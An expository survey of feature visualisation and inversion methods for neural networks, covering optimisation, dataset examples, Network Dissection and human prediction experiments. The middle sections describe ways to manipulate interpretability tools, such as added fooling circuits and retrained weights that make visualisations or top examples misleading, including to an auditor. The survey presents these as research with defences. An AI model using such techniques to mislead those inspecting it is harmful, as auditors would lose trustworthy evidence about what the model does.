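# Visualising and inverting neural network features without optimisation

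## Visualising and inverting features, and how optimisation does both

Feature visualisation and feature inversion are ways of studying a trained neural network by turning its internal numbers into something a person can look at, usually a picture. Feature visualisation looks for inputs that make a chosen part of the network respond. Inversion starts from the numbers that one particular input produced inside the network and works back towards that input. Researchers mostly do both by optimisation, adjusting the pixels of a random image step by step until the network's response meets some target. This works on almost any network, but it often produces strange pictures, every new question needs a new search, and someone with access to the network can alter it so that the search produces the wrong picture. Other methods may need training or fitting beforehand, sometimes a great deal of it, but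 can then handle a new query without a gradient search over inputs.

### Units, representations and directions

Much of this work concerns networks that classify images. Such a network is a series of layers, each of which computes an array of numbers from the array before it. In a fully connected layer, each number comes from one neuron, which adds up its inputs using learned weights and, in most designs, replaces a negative total with zero. In a convolutional layer, the network slides a small filter across the image, and the results form a grid, called a channel, with one number per position. A "unit" is a neuron or a channel. Its activation is the number or grid it produces for a given input, and a layer's activations together are its representation of that input. AlexNet, the classifier behind many of the early experiments, takes in an image of 227 by 227 pixels in three colours, or about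 155,000 numbers, and its last layer outputs 1,000 numbers, one per class.

Single units are convenient to study, but many respond to several unrelated subjects, so recent work often treats a feature as a direction in activation space. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues, in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, write this as f(x) = v · g(x), where g(x) is the representation of the input x and v is a fixed list of weights. The feature's value is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. If v has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, the feature is a single unit. Useful directions often come from a sparse autoencoder, a second model that rewrites each representation as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary.

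People ask two questions about features, and the answers are easy to confuse. The first is what excites a feature in general, across all possible inputs. For a unit that signals "bell pepper", a good answer is a picture of whatever makes the unit respond, even if that is shiny green skin and not a whole pepper. The second is what a representation retains about one particular input. If a network turns a photograph into 1,000 numbers, the question is how much of the photograph those numbers still determine. The answer is the set of all images that the network maps to the same numbers, which are called preimages. The representation has kept whatever all the preimages share and lost whatever varies among them.

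### Activation maximisation

The optimisation answer to the first question is activation maximisation. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, write it as

x* = argmax a(x) − R(x)

where a(x) is the activation of the chosen feature and R(x) is a penalty, the regulariser. The network's weights stay fixed and only the image changes. Starting from random pixels, each step adds a small multiple of the gradient of a(x), which is the change to the pixels that raises the activation fastest, and subtracts a small multiple of the gradient of R(x).

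Without R, the search usually ends in fine-grained noise. Nguyen and colleagues show such an image for the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, a close copy of AlexNet. The network classifies the image as a bell pepper, but a person cannot recognise anything in it. R lowers the score of images that do not look natural, so it acts as the prior, an assumption from outside the network about what inputs are like.

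In practice R is crude. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, penalise extreme pixel values and, with a second penalty called total variation, differences between neighbouring pixels. The first penalty matters because increasing the contrast can be enough to raise an activation in a network without normalisation layers. Standard total variation left isolated bright spikes in their reconstructions, and a higher exponent removed the spikes but blurred the image. They also shift the image by a few random pixels at each step, which gives larger and crisper structures. None of these techniques contains any information about peppers. They make the image smoother and more regular, and the hope is that the network's gradient will supply the rest.

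### Preimage search

For the second question, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, search for a preimage:

x* = argmin ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖² + R(x)

Here x₀ is the source input and f(x₀) is its representation in the chosen layer. The search is for an image whose representation is as close as possible to f(x₀). It starts from noise, so only f(x₀) and R guide it.

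The search was run on 100 photographs and every layer of a copy of AlexNet. The remaining mismatch, measured as a percentage of the typical distance between the representations of two different photographs, rarely passed 20% and averaged 8.5% at the last layer. Images recovered from the convolutional layers were recognisable as the original photograph but grew fuzzier with depth. From the last layers, the search recovered rearranged parts of the subject. For example, a photograph of one flamingo produced several flamingos, or pieces of them, at various positions and sizes. Five searches using the same 1,000 numbers from the last layer gave five visibly different pictures that the network treats as practically equivalent, which shows how little that layer records about where things are.

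In the same experiments, weakening the smoothness penalty a hundredfold reduced the mismatch at the last layer from 8.5% to 5.3%. But they report that with a considerably weaker penalty, the images hardly resemble natural ones. The image that most closely matches the representation is not the most believable one, and R sets the balance between the two.

### The same problem with two numbers

To illustrate the choices with a toy case, let the input be two independent numbers, x₁ and x₂, with mean 0 and variances 1 and 3. The feature is their sum, h = x₁ + x₂, and an unknown source input has produced h = 4. Every point on the line x₁ + x₂ = 4 is a preimage.

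Gradient search from (0, 0) gives (2, 2), because the sum depends equally on both numbers and the search raises them at the same rate until it reaches the line. From (3, −1) it stops at (4, 0), which matches h just as well but puts x₁ four standard deviations from its mean. The search does not account for x₂ usually varying more than x₁.

A regulariser can add that. Activation maximisation on h has no solution without one, because h can grow without bound. The solution for the same feature depends on the regulariser R. With R = (x₁² + x₂²)/2, which treats the two numbers alike, the maximum is at (1, 1). With R = x₁²/2 + x₂²/6, which matches their true variances, it is at (1, 3).

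Methods that avoid the search give other answers to h = 4, and each answer is typical of a family.

Retrieval searches stored data for the example whose h is closest to 4, and might find (0.6, 3.3). This example is certain to be realistic because it is real data, but its numbers sum to 3.9, and it does not show by itself that h is a sum rather than, say, a function of the second number only.

One can also average all the preimages, weighting each by how likely it is. This gives (1, 3), because the total divides in proportion to the variances. A decoder, a second network trained to reconstruct inputs from representations, tends towards this average if its training penalises squared error. Closed-form inversion computes it with a formula from variances and correlations measured beforehand. The average is an excellent answer in two dimensions, but with photographs it can be a blur, because the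 average of many sharp pictures is seldom sharp. Mahendran and Vedaldi pointed out in 2016 that an "average pre-image" is a poor guide to what the representation does not determine.

A sampler addresses that by returning (1 + t, 3 − t), with a fresh random t of mean 0 and variance 0.75 each time. Every draw sums to exactly 4, and the spread of the draws shows what h does not determine. Conditional generators aim to do the same for images by producing many of them from one representation.

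Ordinary backpropagation sends the value 4 back through the addition to both inputs, giving (4, 4). Applying the feature to these values gives 8. The error is not just one of size, because the backward signal, or vector-Jacobian product (VJP), measures how h depends on each input at that point rather than estimating what the inputs were. Here h depends equally on both. *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* (Shu, 2026) bases its method on this distinction. Techniques that project activations backward through a network use the VJP or a modified version of it.

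Finally, the answer can be a description in words rather than an input. For example, a fair description of h = 4 is "both numbers are probably positive, and the second is probably larger". Some recent methods describe activations in roughly this way. When the input was text, other methods try to recover its wording.

### What counts as a good answer

Realism and faithfulness are standards for both visualisation and inversion. Realism is how closely an output resembles natural inputs. Faithfulness is how much the output depends on what the studied feature encodes, rather than on the prior or on parts of the source input that reached the output without passing through the feature.

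Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) make the tension between the two precise in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*. They look for a distribution q over images that keeps the average activation s(x) above a set level while having the smallest possible Kullback–Leibler divergence from the distribution p of natural images. The solution is q(x) ∝ p(x)·exp(βs(x)). Every natural image remains possible under q, but its weight increases with how much it excites the feature, and β sets how strong this effect is. In the two-number case with β = 1, q is a cloud of points centred on (1, 3). For images, they sample from q with a diffusion model, which turns noise into a picture step by step, and use the feature's activation to guide the sampling. Their paper uses "faithful" in a narrower sense, to mean only that the images excite the feature strongly. An image can do that even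 when most of what it shows comes from the prior.

Faithfulness has no standard measure. The closest is re-encoding similarity, which measures how close the output's representation is to the target after another pass through the network. The answer (4, 4) fails this test. But (4, 0) passes it perfectly, so a good score rules out some bad answers without showing that an answer is good.

The other common measures concern appearance:

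- FID (Fréchet inception distance) compares a set of outputs with a set of real images through the mean and spread of their activations in some fixed network, and lower is better.
- SSIM (structural similarity) compares two images patch by patch in brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 when they are identical.
- LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) is the distance between two images in the activations of a trained network, and lower means more alike.
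- Pixel cosine is the cosine of the angle between two images written out as long lists of pixel values, so it ignores overall scale: (2, 2) and (4, 4) get the same score against any source.

FID measures realism. In inversion work, the other three usually measure likeness to the source input, which is not always a method's aim. Shu (2026), in *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, applied Mahendran and Vedaldi's preimage search to the deepest features of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, and got an SSIM of 0.075 and an LPIPS of 0.99 on ImageNet photographs. Raw backpropagation did slightly worse, at 0.048 and about 1.10. Both methods reconstruct the photographs poorly, but this counts against preimage search only if the aim is to recover the photograph. Mahendran and Vedaldi wrote that they wanted images that differ from the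 source but have the same representation, because those show what the network ignores.

### Why look for alternatives

The most familiar complaint about optimised images is that they look unnatural. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, attribute this to the gradient, which often has large components in the fine, rapidly varying patterns that networks are sensitive to. Photographs consist mostly of slow variation, so the search moves away from them from the start. Optimisation also tends to push activations far outside their usual range. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026), which applies the technique to a model that predicts brain responses, an optimised picture activated the model's face area roughly four times as strongly as a photograph of a face did. Such a picture shows the model in a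 state that photographs may never produce. Human viewers also often struggle to interpret these images.

Optimisation has improved, so it would be unfair to judge it by the methods of ten years ago. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts the image until the distribution of activations in several layers matches that of real reference images, rather than maximising the activation. For units inside the network, it gives more weight to the activations that matter to the unit being visualised. CLIP, a separate model that matches pictures to captions, correctly named the class of 66.6% of the VITAL images made for ResNet-50, compared with 6.7% of images from an older standard method and 69.1% of real photographs.

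A score that depends on the network under study can be very good for images that other observers would struggle to recognise. An earlier method, DeepInversion, had a better FID than VITAL on ResNet-50 (35.8 against 58.8), but this FID was computed from ResNet-50's own features. ResNet-50 also assigned every DeepInversion image to the right class, while CLIP recognised only 29.9% of them. Some of the realism of VITAL's images, however, comes from the reference photographs, and it is hard to tell how much.

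Researchers have also applied the search to new kinds of network. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (Szokalski and Modrzejewski, 2026) uses it on Stable Diffusion, an image generator that works on compressed codes of pictures, and obtains recognisable roses, cables and human figures for some sparse-autoencoder features. The search had to start from an image generated with the feature turned up. Without that start, it produced only noise for every channel they tried.

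This dependence on the starting point causes different problems for the two questions. In preimage search, different starts lead to different results. In Shu's paper on source-grounded inversion, images from three random starts matched the target features about equally well, but all three had little in common with the source image. The picture from a single run therefore partly reflects the random seed, not just the layer's features. In activation maximisation, the problem is more often that the results vary too little. Nguyen and colleagues note that different random starts tend to converge on similar images, so the images for a unit that responds to both human and lion faces may show only one of them. A search that starts from a real photograph can also raise the activation with changes too small to notice, which produces an adversarial example and explains nothing about the unit.

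Optimisation is slow, which limits what people can do with it. In 2014 Mahendran and Vedaldi needed about 60 seconds on a processor to invert HOG, a hand-designed image descriptor. A trained inverse took two or three seconds but was much less accurate, with a mismatch of 66% against 28%. Researchers have since used some of the speed of newer hardware to run longer searches. Zhu and Cangelosi run 1,000 steps per image, and *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026), a study of pathology models, reports 8,192 iterations for each inverted activation. VITAL takes about 40 seconds for a class and two to three minutes for a unit inside the network. At that rate a layer of 2,000 channels would take three or four days, and the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder can be many times larger.

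The last reason is the most serious for anyone using these pictures as evidence. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) built a "fooling circuit" in the Inception-V1 network. They added a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from the images that arise during a search, which is easy because the search starts from noise and its images never look much like photographs. When the input is a photograph, the circuit passes on the activation of the original unit, such as one for feathers; otherwise it passes on the activation of a different unit, such as one for doughnuts. The search then produces doughnuts for a unit that responds to feathers whenever the input is a photograph. They did this to the entire last layer, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 69.1% to 68.7%.

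Geirhos and colleagues concede that few people will meet a network with such a circuit in it. Their second experiment uses an unaltered Inception-V1. If an optimised "cat" image explains how the network recognises cats, it ought to activate much the same units on the way to the last layer as photographs of cats do. They compared the activations layer by layer, on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. Through the first two thirds of the network, the similarity between optimised images and photographs of the same class was around 0. It rose only in the last third. The experiment covers only one network and one visualisation method, and some difference in the early layers is harmless, because a drawing of a cat need not have the texture of a photograph. The low similarity in the middle layers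 is harder to dismiss, since those layers supposedly respond to parts of objects.

Geirhos and colleagues also prove that, for neural networks in general, knowing exactly which inputs give a unit its highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are, doesn't guarantee a better prediction of its response to another input than guessing the midpoint of those activations. This holds even for convex functions. The result covers the worst case, so visualisations may still be informative about most real units, but that would need to be shown by experiment.

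The attack that gives Bareeva and colleagues' NeurIPS 2025 paper its title leaves no trace in the architecture, unlike an added circuit, which an inspector could find there. They retrain the existing weights so that the search arrives at a picture chosen in advance, while the network's behaviour on real images stays nearly the same. On ResNet-50, accuracy fell by about one percentage point. As a defence, they propose looking at real images instead of relying on the search. After the attack, the test photographs that activated the altered feature most strongly still showed much the same subjects as before. This check has limits too, because in earlier work by Nanfack and others, which they cite, retraining also changed the top-ranked real images.

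## Showing the real inputs that excite a unit most

The simplest alternative to optimising an input is to look through existing ones. This method runs a dataset through the network, records how strongly a unit responds to each item, and shows the items with the highest activations. It needs no gradients or training. The results are always realistic, but it is harder to judge whether they faithfully show what the unit responds to, because they also depend on the dataset.

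### From a dataset to a page of examples

Ranking inputs for a channel requires reducing its grid of activations to a single number, either the largest entry or the sum of the squares of all the entries. The largest entry favours images with one strong spot, while the sum favours images that excite the channel over a wide area, so the two can rank the same images differently.

The next step is to keep the k inputs that produce the highest activations for each unit. A running list of the top k for each unit is enough, so there is no need to store every activation. One pass over the dataset covers all the units.

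Whole images often don't make clear which feature a unit responds to. If the ten images that excite a unit most all show kitchens, it might respond to kitchens, kettles or tiled walls. Each entry in a channel's grid depends mainly on one region of the image, so one can crop the image to the region around the strongest entry. With text, one can highlight the word with the highest activation and show some of the words before it.

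The strongest examples are also a tiny and possibly unrepresentative sample of the inputs a unit responds to. *FADE* (2025), which evaluates descriptions of language-model features, therefore samples from each feature's 1,000 strongest examples instead of taking the very top ones. Those 1,000 are still only 0.001% of its dataset. Other papers sample from much further down the ranking. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) samples 16 examples from anywhere above the median activation. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten of the strongest examples, then divides all the inputs that activate the feature into four equal groups by strength and adds five from each.

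Researchers have not settled on how many examples to show for each unit, but one is too few. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) argues that keeping only the strongest context leaves many features without a discernible meaning. It instead keeps contexts whose activation exceeds a fixed threshold, and drops any feature with fewer than four. These choices can change a study's conclusions. In much of this work, a language model writes a description of a feature from its examples, and the description is then scored by how well it predicts the feature's activations. According to *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), choices in that pipeline dominate the variance in the scores, so a difference between two published scores may have little to do with the features.

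### Network Dissection: turning overlap into a score

A person looking at a page of examples has to guess what they have in common. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced this guess with a measurement. They merged several labelled image collections into one dataset, Broden, with labels for scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Most of the labels are marked pixel by pixel, so a black pixel on a cat's leg has the labels "cat", "leg" and "black".

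For each channel k, they collect its activations at every position in every image and find the threshold T that only 0.5% of them exceed. They then enlarge the channel's grid to the size of the labels and mark every pixel where the activation is at least T. This gives a mask M(x) for each image x. If L(x) is the set of pixels with the label for concept c, the score is

IoU(k, c) = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|

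The sums run over the images with labels in the same category as c. IoU, or "intersection over union", equals 1 when the mask and the label coincide everywhere. Bau and colleagues count a channel as a detector for a concept if the score exceeds 0.04, and name it after the concept with the highest score.

A cut-off of 0.04 looks very low. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises it as unexplained and notes that only a small fraction of units pass it, even in the network that does best. The overlap it requires depends on the size of the concept. The mask covers roughly 0.5% of the pixels by construction. If a concept covers 5% of them, a mask that lies entirely on the concept scores only 0.1, and a randomly placed one scores about 0.005. A score of 0.04 then means that about 42% of the mask lies on the concept, which is respectable. If the concept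 covers only 0.5% of the pixels, the same score requires only about 8% of the mask to lie on it, and the other 92% of what strongly excites the unit is something else. Bau and colleagues report that changing the cut-off leaves the ranking of networks stable. That supports using the score to compare networks, but not trusting a single unit's label without further evidence.

Human raters also checked the automatic labels. They saw the 15 most strongly activating patches for each unit of an AlexNet trained to recognise places, and decided whether a phrase described most of them. Among units that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in the last convolutional layer, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%, because Broden has few words for the simple patterns that early units respond to. Later work on compositional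 explanations, which *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units* (2021) builds on, also scores logical combinations such as "bed or sofa", so labels are not limited to single concepts.

Bau and colleagues also used the score to compare the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with random mixtures of them that preserve all the information. The mixtures contained detectors for 80% fewer distinct concepts. In that network, at least, individual channels match nameable concepts far more often than arbitrary directions do.

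### Features inside image generators

Retrieval is now a standard way to examine sparse-autoencoder features, partly because there are so many of them. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, use it on FLUX.1[schnell], a model that turns a text prompt into an image in four denoising steps. Their features come from transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but predict the output of part of a layer from its input. Each transcoder has 49,152 features. The team ran 100,000 prompts through the model and, for every feature and denoising step, kept the five prompts with the highest activation at any position. They then reran those prompts to record where each feature was active, and overlaid the activations on the generated image as a 32 by 32 grid. Because the model generates the images, the "real inputs" here are the prompts and the states the model passes through in ordinary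 use, rather than photographs.

Nobody can look at 49,152 features per transcoder, so Mazur and colleagues rank them by

score(f) = max over t of Z(f, t) · √q(f, t)

where Z is how many standard deviations the feature's peak at step t lies above its mean, and q is the share of prompts for which it is among the 128 most active features. The first factor favours sharp peaks, and the second penalises features that only a few prompts excite. Among the high scorers were features for vertical edges, bicycles, cat eyes, hands gripping objects, mirror reflections and the edges of shadows. These are striking, but they were picked for being distinctive, and they say little about the typical feature.

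Five examples can also leave a feature's meaning unclear. One text feature responds to prompts about Irish flags, Mexico and Santa, and Mazur and colleagues suggest that the common factor is a palette of green, red and white. They may be right, but the examples do not establish it, because the Irish flag is green, white and orange.

Top examples show what excites a feature but not what it does to the rest of the network, which only an intervention can reveal. The strongest examples for another of their features all centre on the word "dog", which makes it look like a dog feature, but tracing its connections suggested that its role is to suppress cats. Reversing it alone on prompts for a dog never produced a cat in 36 attempts. Reversing it while also suppressing the dog features turned the dog into a cat in 36% of images, compared with 3% for suppressing the dog features alone. The combined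 test suppressed the dog features less strongly, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled.

*D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2026) makes the examples searchable by text. For each sparse-autoencoder feature, it keeps the 64 image patches with the strongest activations, taking only one from each image so that a repetitive image cannot fill the list. SigLIP 2, a model that maps images and text into a shared space, turns each patch into a vector. The average of these vectors, weighted by activation, represents the feature. A user can then type "red dress" and get the feature whose average is closest to the phrase's vector.

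This can return a feature for dresses in general, because the patches show everything that occurs together. Xu and colleagues therefore also subtracted the vector for "dress" from the vector for "red dress" and searched with the difference. To test the retrieved features, they added each one's direction to the model's activations inside the target region during generation. On average, subtraction matched the requested change more closely for all 15 dictionaries they tested on each of three generators. The best single feature achieved up to 86% of the improvement of a reference method that had access to the activations of the desired image, though Xu and colleagues chose the most effective strength separately for each case.

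### What accompanies a response and what causes it

*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) gives the main argument against real examples. Things that occur together in the world also occur together in the examples, so a viewer cannot tell which of them the unit responds to. Optimisation adds only what raises the activation, which separates the causes from things that merely correlate with them.

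For example, suppose a unit's activation equals x₁, and that in the dataset x₁ and x₂ both have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9. When x₁ is 3, x₂ is 2.7 on average, so the top examples have high values of both, and the unit seems to respond to both. The unit's gradient is (1, 0), so a gradient search from (0, 0) changes only x₁ and soon reaches (3, 0), which makes it clear that the unit responds to x₁ alone. However, the data almost never contain such an input, because when x₁ is 3, an x₂ of 0 is about six standard deviations from its expected value.

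The argument is sound, but optimised pictures of real networks are rarely this clean. Olah and colleagues point out that with a strong prior, it may be unclear what came from the network and what from the prior. In one of their own examples, real images helped show what a unit responds to. The optimised picture for this unit, in GoogLeNet, resembled the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. Optimising for several dissimilar pictures produced some without eyes, which suggested that the unit responds mostly to the texture of fur. Photographs from the dataset broadly confirmed this, and one showed a spoon whose texture and colour resembled dog fur. Because a spoon has no face, that photograph rules out the explanation that the unit needs a face, which photographs of dogs would leave open however many there were.

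Varied examples can separate causes from correlates if the dataset contains the right exceptions. Inputs that fail to activate the unit are just as useful. The November 2026 paper on massive activations tests descriptions on "harder negatives", which are texts where a similar feature is active but the one in question is not. If the dataset contains no suitable exception, one can edit an example. In the two-number case, changing (3, 2.7) to (3, 0) leaves the activation at 3, while changing it to (0, 2.7) removes the activation. This shows which number causes the activation without a search, but someone has to think of the right edit. As with optimisation, the edited input may also be one that the network would never normally receive.

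### When another dataset gives another answer

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that the choice of dataset can completely change what a unit appears to mean. BERT is a language model that represents a sentence as 768 numbers. Among Quora questions, the ones that most excited neuron 221 in its last layer were about the meaning of songs. In sentences from Wikipedia, the neuron seemed to respond to historical events, or perhaps to sentences that begin with a date. In novels, the top sentences described people handling objects, such as taking a walkie-talkie out of a coat. Each pattern was convincing enough that someone using only one of these datasets would have had no reason to doubt it.

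To see how common this is, they showed annotators sets of ten sentences without revealing how they had chosen them. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron but in only 14% of random sets, so they were not just imagining the patterns. But the patterns changed with the corpus, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora. Patterns were also just as common for random directions in the representation as for neurons, appearing in 82% of sets, whereas Bau and colleagues found the opposite for image classifiers. These results mean that a clear pattern among the top examples is not enough to show that a unit encodes a concept.

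Bolukbasi and colleagues' explanation is mostly geometric. BERT places sentences with similar content near each other, and each corpus occupies its own part of the space. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be neighbours with something in common, whether or not the direction means anything. Some directions do have a consistent meaning. The researchers counted the word–neuron pairs in which the word's frequency rises or falls steadily as the neuron's activation increases. This was true of 23% to 30% of pairs in any one corpus, but of only 1.9% in all four.

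They recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. For most pairs of corpora, the activations of the top ten sentences from one did not overlap with those from the other, so a single ranking of the combined data would often have shown sentences from only one corpus. The top examples therefore need to be ranked separately for each corpus, or at least checked for their origin. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) checks their origin. It draws prompts from a large mixed corpus and counts how many of its component datasets appear among each neuron's top prompts, finding at least two in every set. This is some reassurance, though two is not many. The paper also studies only neurons that promote a particular next word, which may be a stronger safeguard because one can check their effect without relying on the examples alone.

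A related problem is that the top-ranked inputs can be unrepresentative even within one corpus. Sampling across activation levels helps with this. In the Quora data, the 1% of sentences furthest from the others accounted for 48% of all top-ten places. Removing these outliers did not eliminate the illusion, so better sampling within one corpus is no substitute for a second corpus.

### Inputs that the dataset lacks

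However the images are sampled, they can only show what is in the dataset. If a subject appears in one image in a million, a set of 50,000 images has about a 5% chance of containing it. If the set contains none, a unit that responds strongly only to that subject will look inactive, or its top examples will be images that excite it slightly. Zhu and Cangelosi prefer optimisation partly because of this limited coverage, since optimisation does not need an example to start from. Network Dissection is limited further, because a concept must be labelled in Broden as well as present there. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit for any other concept will score badly, even if its meaning is clear to a person.

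In some dictionaries, most features are active in too few images to be included. Xu and colleagues looked at 184 randomly chosen features in each of 150 sparse autoencoders and counted how many were active in at least 64 images. In one dictionary, which reconstructed the generator's activations almost perfectly, only 0.5% of them were. The share also depended heavily on the type of autoencoder. Across models and layers, two types had similarly coherent patches, but the median share of features with enough images was 75% for one and only 6% for the other. The coherence of the examples is no evidence about the features that had too few images to be included.

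One remedy for missing inputs is to search more data, though rare subjects can require much more. Another is to create the inputs. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) generates new texts similar to those that activate a language model's features, then checks whether the new texts activate them too. Eight of the features studied had an interpretability score above 0.9 but a sensitivity of zero. Their descriptions fitted the retrieved examples, yet none of the new texts activated them. For three of the eight, the reason may be that the new texts opened with the words meant to activate the feature. The other five show that a description can fit every retrieved example and still omit a condition that the feature requires.

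### Changing the top examples on purpose

Someone who controls the network can also change which examples excite a unit most. In *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023) retrained AlexNet so that the images that originally excited each channel most no longer did. In the last convolutional layer, other images took almost all of the top five places in the channels they inspected, and the network's accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. A second attack brought pictures of goldfish into the top images for many channels at once. A third could mislead an auditor, because it made the top images of some units look more balanced between men and women while the network's measured bias hardly changed.

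Using new images does not defend against the first attack, because the change carried over to photographs not used in the retraining. Looking beyond the top examples is more promising. Nanfack and colleagues compared each channel's ranking of images before and after the attack, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The average for the last convolutional layer was 0.53 after the first attack and 0.65 after the goldfish attack. Much of the original ranking survived below the top, so examples from every activation level should still show part of what the channel originally responded to. This will not work for every channel, because the attack completely changed the order of images for some.

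Comparing the examples with an optimised picture is a second check. After the goldfish attack, most of one channel's top images were goldfish, while its optimised picture still suggested cats. The attack by Bareeva and colleagues had the reverse effect. If the two disagree, then, there is reason to look more closely at the unit. Agreement is weaker evidence, because Nanfack and colleagues did not try to alter the optimised pictures, and they warn that attacks that do so may be possible.

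## Human experiments comparing real images with optimised ones

Photographs or an optimised image can look convincing without giving the viewer a correct idea of the unit. A stricter test is to ask the viewer to predict how the unit will respond to a new image. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, similarly defines an explanation's usefulness as the probability of a correct prediction with the explanation minus the probability without it. A group based mainly in Tübingen has run most of the experiments that test pictures of units this way, and optimised images did worse than the group expected.

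### Predicting which image excites a unit

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, studied channels of Inception-V1, also called GoogLeNet. In each trial, a participant saw two new photographs, one with a very high activation for a channel and one with a very low activation, and had to pick the one with the high activation. Reference images on either side of the screen served as clues, nine with very high activations and nine with very low ones. These were ImageNet photographs in one condition and images optimised with the method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert in another, while a control condition had no reference images. Participants had unlimited time, rated their confidence from 1 to 3, and learned the right answer after every trial.

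Ten people familiar with convolutional networks took part in the first experiment, which covered 45 channels from nine layers. They were right 92 ± 2% of the time with photographs and 82 ± 4% with optimised images (margins are two standard errors). Without references they were close to the 50% expected from guessing, so photographs raised accuracy by roughly 40 percentage points and optimised images by roughly 30. Participants were also more confident with photographs, and gave their correct answers about 3.7 seconds sooner. Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs only as a simple baseline.

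The advantage of photographs over optimised images persisted under most of the changes tested. It appeared in most layers, and also for nine channels chosen because their optimised images looked easy to interpret. In a second experiment, with 80 channels, ten experts and 13 lay people did about equally well, and both groups did better with photographs. With one strongly activating reference, accuracy was 73 ± 4% for photographs and 64 ± 5% for optimised images. With nine high and nine low references, it was 91 ± 3% and 72 ± 4%. The extra examples therefore helped about twice as much when they were photographs.

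These averages hide large differences between channels. For one channel, four of the ten participants in the first experiment answered correctly with optimised references and nine with photographs. For another, the numbers were reversed. In the difficult cases, the references often varied a lot or had nothing in common that a person could easily name. Borowski and colleagues say they were often surprised when participants got the answer right, and could not tell how they had done it.

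The optimised reference images also activated the channels about ten times as strongly as the reference photographs. Stopping the optimisation early removes this difference, but the resulting images have little contrast and show hardly any meaningful features. With this method, optimised images seem to become legible only at activations that photographs do not reach.

### Predicting the effect of hiding part of an image

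This task cannot test the main argument for optimisation, that it separates what causes a response from what merely appears alongside the cause. Suppose a unit responds to feathers. Its top photographs will mostly show birds, and the new photograph that strongly excites it will probably show one too. A participant who wrongly believes that the unit responds to beaks will still choose correctly.

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues asked people to predict the effect of an intervention. They took a photograph that strongly excites a unit and made two copies, each with a plain square hiding about 16% of the image. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that excited the unit more. If the unit responds to a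 dog's head, for example, the right choice is the copy in which the head is still visible.

The experiment covered 18 units from nine layers of Inception-V1. Each of five groups of 50 crowd workers saw a different kind of reference:

- nine optimised images;
- nine photographs;
- a mixture of five photographs and four optimised images;
- photographs blurred everywhere except in the region that matters most to the unit;
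- no references at all.

Accuracy was 67 ± 4% with optimised images and 60 ± 3% without references. It was between 66% and 67% with photographs, blurred photographs and the mixture. Only the group without references differed significantly from the others, so optimised images helped participants understand causes no more than photographs did, and both helped only a little.

People could do better than chance without references because some parts of a photograph matter to many units. Always choosing the copy that leaves the main object more visible, without knowing anything about the unit, scored 63 ± 1%. A rule based only on how much the hidden pixels varied also scored 63%. The best group of participants beat these rules by about four percentage points.

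Carelessness among the crowd workers is unlikely to explain the results. Two of the researchers did the whole experiment themselves and scored only one to six points higher. Another 260 crowd workers repeated a version of the 2020 task and were right 84 ± 3% of the time with photographs and 65 ± 3% with optimised images, so crowd workers could use the references when the task allowed it.

However, the intervention is crude, because a square of fixed size may hide only part of what the unit responds to, along with things it ignores. For some photographs, moving the square between its two positions barely changed the unit's activation, and participants tended to do worse on these. The result is good evidence against a large causal advantage for this kind of optimised image, but the experiment could have missed a small one.

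Photographs lost their lead in the occlusion task. In the 2020 task, participants could choose whichever photograph looked more like the strongly activating references. Overall likeness is much less useful in the occlusion task because both candidates are copies of the same photograph. Some of the earlier advantage of photographs may therefore have come from matching similar images rather than from a better understanding of the unit.

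### Larger and newer models

Units might be easier to understand in larger models, because with more units there is less need for one to respond to several unrelated things. Training on more data also tends to make a model's decisions more like those of people. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested these ideas with the 2020 task. It compared nine models with between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters, trained on about one million to 400 million images. More than 1,900 people took part, and about 30 judged each unit.

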